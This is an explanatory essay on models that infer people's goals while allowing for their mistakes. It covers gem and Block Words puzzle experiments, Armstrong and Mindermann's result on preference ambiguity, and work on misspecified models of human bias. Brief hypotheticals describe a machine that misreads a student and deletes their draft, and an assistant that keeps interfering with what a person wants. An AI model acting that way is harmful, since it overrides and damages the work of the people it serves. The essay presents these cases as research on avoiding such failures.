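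Zhang and colleagues also found that a model of a player who plans as they go matched people's answers much better than a model of one who plans everything in advance and always ranks achievable goals above impossible ones. The participants had good reason to expect the first kind of player because most of them had behaved that way themselves. When they faced an impossible puzzle, they took about 15 steps on average before realising it was impossible.

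This supports the idea that observers expect people to act before they have thought everything through. It is less direct evidence for the model of Alanqary and colleagues, because the Sokoban goals were impossible from the start, whereas the agent in the gem puzzle made its own goal impossible to reach. Zhang and colleagues also used a different planner and did not test the same Boltzmann model.

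### Noticing a mistake and naming it

Besides asking what the agent wanted, Alanqary and colleagues asked viewers about mistakes, but only after the last two trajectories each person watched. When the agent had made a mistake, 81% of viewers noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70% in Block Words. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. But when the agent made an action mistake, viewers correctly identified what had gone wrong only 20% of the time.

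This fits poorly with the paper's claim that people intuitively distinguish the different kinds of mistake. If viewers could clearly tell a slip from a bad plan, they should have recognised a slip more than one time in five. But the sample is small. Two questions for each of the 45 people analysed gives about 90 answers, and if the last two trajectories were typical of the set, only about a quarter of those concerned slips.

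The correct answer also isn't obvious, because no real person lost concentration and took a wrong step in these animations. The researchers drew a path meant to look like a slip, so a "wrong" answer means that the viewer disagreed with them. As with the forgotten keys, a few false steps can fit either explanation.

People could still allow for mistakes without being able to classify them, since an observer can be confident about the goal without knowing whether a slip or a bad plan caused the mistake. The judgements about goals support the weaker claim that people allow for mistakes. The type of mistake matters more for forgiving or teaching someone, which Alanqary and colleagues give as reasons to study mistakes, because a pupil who slipped needs different help from one who planned badly.

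## Whether modelling mistakes is enough to learn what people want

The experiments with observers suggest that people allow for mistakes when they judge what somebody wants, whereas Xuan worried in 2020 that machines would not. Concluding that a machine with a model like this one would learn what people want requires four further premises.

### Premise 1: matching human observers helps to find true goals

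The 2021 correlations measure how well a model's inferences agree with those of viewers, not whether those inferences are correct. A model could score perfectly by making all the same errors as the viewers, but a machine meant to help someone has to identify that person's actual goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2020, using trajectories that five people had produced in the two puzzles, 30 from each person. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in Block Words. Random guessing would be right 33% and 20% of the time, respectively. When perfect planners generated the trajectories, SIPS was right 80% of the time in both puzzles. When simulated agents planned exactly as SIPS assumed, it was right 87% of the time in Block Words. SIPS therefore inferred people's goals about as accurately as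 those of perfect planners in the gem puzzle, but somewhat less accurately than those of either kind of simulated agent in Block Words.

This is encouraging, but five people is a very small sample. The figures show that SIPS can often find real people's goals. They average over good and bad plans, so they don't show how often it does so when those people make mistakes.

### Premise 2: a machine can know how people err

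Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot give a machine this knowledge. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If π is the behaviour, then

p(R) = π

Suppose the observer already knows π, meaning everything the person would do in every situation, and has to work out p and R. Every R is compatible with π, because for any R there is a planner that produces π. The simplest example is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the observer already knows all of the person's behaviour.

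The usual way to choose between theories that fit the data equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and found that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and does it perfectly.
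- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

These explanations are short because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to say how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are therefore longer, but they present this as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another that predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

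In the gem puzzle, an agent that locks the red gem out of reach could be a short-sighted planner that wants the gem or a careful planner that wants never to have it. Alanqary and colleagues rule out the careful planner by assuming that the agent wants one of the gems and plans in a limited way, an idea they took from research on human planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and see them as the way to resolve this ambiguity. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Xuan made a similar point in an online comment, saying that people from similar cultures have similar expectations about goals, and that inferring goals is harder without those expectations.

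But shared assumptions can be wrong. Alanqary and colleagues fitted their model to observers' judgements, so its parameters describe the mistakes that observers expect. Nobody measured how often people who build words out of blocks actually confuse one word with another.

### What a wrong theory of mistakes costs

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late because they underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

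To measure the effect of such errors, Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of agent in small mazes. A learner inferred what each agent wanted, then planned the best route for achieving it. The learner's score was the share of the maximum true reward that this route earned. For Boltzmann agents, a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise scored 90.7%, while one that assumed perfect planning scored 8.5%.

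Shah and colleagues also let a neural network learn how the agents planned. It scored 89.5% on average when they first trained it on tasks where the agent's goals were known, compared with 79.7% for always assuming Boltzmann noise and 67.0% for always assuming perfect planning. Without that training, the network had to start from the assumption that agents plan almost perfectly. When they removed that assumption too, one version scored 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

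Learning helped less with the agents most like those of Alanqary and colleagues. With short-sighted agents that made no random errors, the network earned 81.0% even after practice, less than the 82.8% earned by assuming perfect planning. The networks of 2019 also planned poorly. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planning program earned 98.1% and the network 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in what psychologists already know.

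The theoretical results are more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the observer's model of behaviour is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about what actions do, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. An error in the Boltzmann noise parameter, however, does no harm in their analysis.

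Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If two people care only slightly about an outcome, a Boltzmann model predicts nearly random behaviour from both, even if they want opposite things. A tiny change in the behaviour can then reverse the inference about what a person wants.

These results describe worst cases across an enormous variety of reward functions. They show that a small error can be disastrous for some reward functions, but not that it usually is. An observer who knows that the agent wants one of three gems is much safer. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the possibilities might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward function is still among them.

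Even with only a few possible goals, a wrong model of the agent can make goal inference less accurate. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the simulated agents in Block Words a cruder heuristic than SIPS assumed, SIPS's success rate fell from 87% to 43%, though the agents' erratic behaviour again explains part of the drop.

If an observer models a person's mistakes correctly, a mistake can reveal more about what the person wants than a good decision would. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing a route near a hole. A rational person would move away from the hole whatever they wanted, so their choice wouldn't reveal their preferences. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward that is.

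### Mistakes the model leaves out

The agent in the 2021 model never lacks information, so it cannot forget anything or misunderstand the rules. In this model, even forgetting one's keys has to count as a slip or poor planning.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski built a model of forgetting in *More Than Irrational* (2025), and they list the 2021 paper among those without a general account of memory. Their simulated agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At every step, it may forget any of the times it saw the object, but it otherwise acts sensibly on what it remembers. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the agent learned to look at the object for longer. At 70% it went back to check, and at 100% it guessed without looking.

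The observer in this study estimated the probability of forgetting from 100 steps of behaviour, with an average error of less than 0.01. However, all the users were simulated, and the observer knew both their goal and the form of their forgetting. It inferred only how forgetful they were and what they currently believed. Inferring the goal as well would be harder, because someone who turns back may have forgotten something or changed their mind.

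People can also be wrong about how the world works, as when someone misunderstands a machine's controls. Xuan pointed this out in another online comment and recommended a method by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine that infers a person's mistaken beliefs from their actions.

Another limitation is that Alanqary and colleagues draw every agent's search budget from the same distribution. Jacob and colleagues instead inferred how much each agent or group plans, as well as what it wants. In mazes with simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, their method predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, but the agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

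The gains were much smaller with real people. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when players were grouped by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an established model that varies a different part of the search. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they rose with players' strength and the time they had for each move. A tutor might find this useful, but chess players all want to win, so the chess results are little evidence that knowing someone's budget helps a machine discover an unknown goal.

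### Premise 3: the true goal is among those considered

An observer's probabilities for the possible goals always add up to 1, so if the true goal is missing from the list, the observer will divide all the probability among wrong ones. Someone who walks through the gem maze just to collect keys will therefore look like someone who wants a gem. A more forgiving model of mistakes makes this worse, because the observer can then attribute evidence that the person doesn't want a gem to mistakes.

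In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested 100 people on a version of Block Words without a short list of possible words. They told participants that the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 candidates depending on the scenario. Each participant watched 8 of the 16 scenarios, typing guesses and removing the ones that no longer seemed likely.

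The new version of SIPS generates its own candidates by using the statistics of English spelling to complete the letters already stacked into words. It then checks whether someone who wanted each word would have acted as the agent did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared its guesses with people's using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The best version scored 0.35. A model that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and models that completed words without checking them against the agent's actions scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Guesses from two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44, so the model still doesn't capture some of what people do.

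The results also show that a model can match people more closely while being less accurate. The version most similar to people tracked only two guesses at a time and gave the true word an average probability of 0.15. With ten guesses, the model was slightly less like people but gave the true word an average probability of 0.18. People tended to hold on to guesses they had formed from the first few moves, and a machine that copies people closely will do this too.

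The study also used a different model of the agent. The agent does a limited search to estimate how many moves from its goal each option would leave it, then chooses between the options with the Boltzmann formula. The model has no term for goal mistakes, and none of the four groups of scenarios was about misspelling. Widening the set of goals therefore meant dropping the kind of mistake on which the full 2021 model had done best in this puzzle. The new model also fitted people's guesses slightly better when the agent used a less informed search method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, with so many possible goals, people may not imagine another person's planning in detail.

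Even this larger set of goals came from a dictionary. No such list exists for what people want from a day or a career, and many of their goals are steps towards other goals. The 2020 paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests representing goals as hierarchies.

### Premise 4: it is clear what counts as a mistake

In the puzzles, the researchers decide what the agent wants, so anything that gets in the way is a mistake. In ordinary life, somebody has to judge what counts as a mistake. Xuan gives unplanned social media use as one example of behaviour that machines misread. Suppose a man opens an app to answer a message and is still scrolling an hour later. He may be scrolling out of habit, with no goal in mind. He may have made an error, because he meant to stop and did not foresee how hard that would be. Or he may prefer scrolling to whatever else he could be doing.

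The 2021 model could treat the error as a failure to plan ahead, but it has no term for habit, and in the last case there is no mistake to model. More observation may not settle the question either. Deleting the app the next morning could reflect what he really values or passing guilt. Asking him would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

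Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machines should help with the goals "we most value, rather than those we appear to be acting towards". A machine needs a standard for telling the two apart, and Bayes' rule does not provide one. In the online comments, Xuan argues that researchers who assume people maximise reward have already taken a view on what value and rationality are, and prefers to talk about people's "reasons for action". If the man wants to stop scrolling so that he can spend the evening with his children, that reason is part of what makes the hour of scrolling a mistake, but a list of goals with probabilities attached leaves it out.

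In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton question whether preferences adequately represent human values. If they don't, a machine could infer all of the man's preferences correctly and still fail to determine whether he had made a mistake.

### Helping someone who makes mistakes

An assistant can learn about people's goals from what they say as well as what they do. In 2024, Xuan and three colleagues presented an assistant called CLIPS, short for Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search. It infers a person's goal from both their actions and their instructions, using a language model to judge how likely the person would be to give each instruction if they had a particular plan in mind. If someone asks for help reaching the red gem, the assistant has less need to work out why they wasted a key. Language models have improved greatly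 since then, so CLIPS is now mainly of historical interest, but Skalse and Abate also recommend combining sources of evidence as one remedy.

Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant to help their forgetful agents. It could do nothing, remind an agent of what the agent had seen for a small penalty, or tell the agent where to go for a larger one. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone and gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It told the most forgetful agents where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. These agents were simulated too, and the assistant knew which end of the corridor was correct.

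An assistant for real people would often be less certain. If it mistook a preference for an error, it would keep interfering with what the person wanted to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned in 2020 that even helpful uses of goal inference could reduce people's autonomy, and said such systems should have the willing consent of those they help. They were more worried about surveillance and manipulation, where the person being watched cannot correct the machine.
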